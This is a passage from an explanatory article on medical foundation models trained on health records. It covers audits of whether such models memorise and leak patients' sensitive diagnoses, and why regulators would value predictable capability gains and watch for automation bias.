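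Coded records contain no names, but a sequence of diagnoses and dates can be unique to one person. Tonekaboni and colleagues gave EHRMamba2 the opening of a patient's record, removed the codes for a sensitive condition, and checked whether the model would predict that condition anyway. For mental health diagnoses, its AUROC was 0.604 with only basic facts such as age and 0.724 with the first 50 codes. For infectious diseases, the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.742.

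A correct prediction is not necessarily a leak, since a good model should recognise signs of disease in patients it has never seen. In one case EHRMamba2 predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which Tonekaboni and colleagues accept as sound reasoning. In another it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the simulated timelines of a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers treat this as a warning sign because the patient's record contained so little. The example is weak, though, because heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

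In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) separated memory from medical reasoning by adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each training patient's record. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so a model can do better than guessing only by remembering the individual. The researchers trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, then tested whether it could recover the labels.

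The model could barely recover the labels of patients in its training data. Its AUROC for these patients rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the point where it predicted new patients best, while its AUROC for patients outside the training data stayed at 0.5. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, the researchers also trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted, and that model recovered the labels almost perfectly.

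They also tested whether the model would reveal a patient's depression when given a short opening that matched only that patient in the training data. The model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of timelines for training patients and 16.8% for patients it had never seen, so there was no sign of a leak. However, the test could have missed some memorised facts, because the openings were deliberately short and the diagnosis first appeared more than 1,000 tokens into the record for about two-thirds of patients.

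The audit is reassuring about one fairly small model. A forecast for larger models would require varying model size, number of patients and length of training together, which Stibbe and colleagues have not yet done. The number of parameters per patient is a crude guide to how much room a model has to memorise individuals. The audited model had about 217, and Comet-L has about 8.5. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on Comet's patients would have nearly 850.

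Memorisation may grow gradually and still cause a sudden problem, because an attacker may need many codes in a row to be exactly right before a record identifies somebody. Tests with random labels would detect the growth earlier, because they can pick up slight memorisation long before the model can reproduce a record.

The patients whose privacy is most at risk are those with rare diseases, whom doctors would most like a model to learn from. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that patients with rare conditions, and those over 85, are easier to identify even in records without names. Showing a model the same few cases many times could make it memorise those patients as well as learn the disease. Researchers could measure what it learned about the disease by testing it on other patients who have it. To measure memorisation, they could add random labels to the repeated records and test whether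 the model recalls them.

### Why a regulator would prefer predictable gains

Regulators approve a device for particular uses, which is difficult when a model can take on any task. Moor and colleagues point out that a developer can test a brain-scan model for one cancer, but can't anticipate every way a model might fail if users can ask it to diagnose any disease. They want regulators and developers to state which uses they have tested, and models to warn users who go beyond them. Some answers would also be hard to check. A hospital might need a radiologist, a pathologist and a cancer specialist to judge a treatment that a model recommends from a scan and a tissue slide.

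If gains are predictable, a regulator can ask for a forecast before a developer trains a larger version. Suppose three sizes of a model answer 70%, 76% and 82% of dosing questions correctly, and the developer forecasts 88% for the next, plus or minus 3 points. A result of 87% would support the forecast and the reasoning behind the earlier approval. A result of 75% would call for an investigation. So should 97%, because the test questions may have leaked into the training data or the model may have gained abilities that nobody has examined for harm. If abilities jump without warning, each new size needs testing from the beginning.

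Predictable improvements in a model can still carry risks. Moor and colleagues cite evidence that social bias can increase with model size, and they warn that any flaw in a foundation model will spread to the applications developers build on it. Stanford researchers also point to automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to accept a model's answer even when it is wrong. If a model improves from 80% to 95% accuracy, it makes fewer mistakes, but doctors may also catch a smaller share of them. Over 100 patients, a doctor who catches 15 of the weaker model's 20 errors misses 5, and a doctor who trusts the better model and catches none of its 5 errors also misses 5.

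The value of predictability also depends on how a model's output is used. When C2S-Scale proposed a drug, researchers tested it on cells before anyone considered giving it to a patient, so a surprising new ability carried little risk and a wrong answer would only have wasted laboratory time. When a model recommends a dose at the bedside, a tired doctor may be the only check before the patient receives it. A regulator could reasonably welcome unexpected abilities in a model used for laboratory research but require forecasts of what a bedside model will do.
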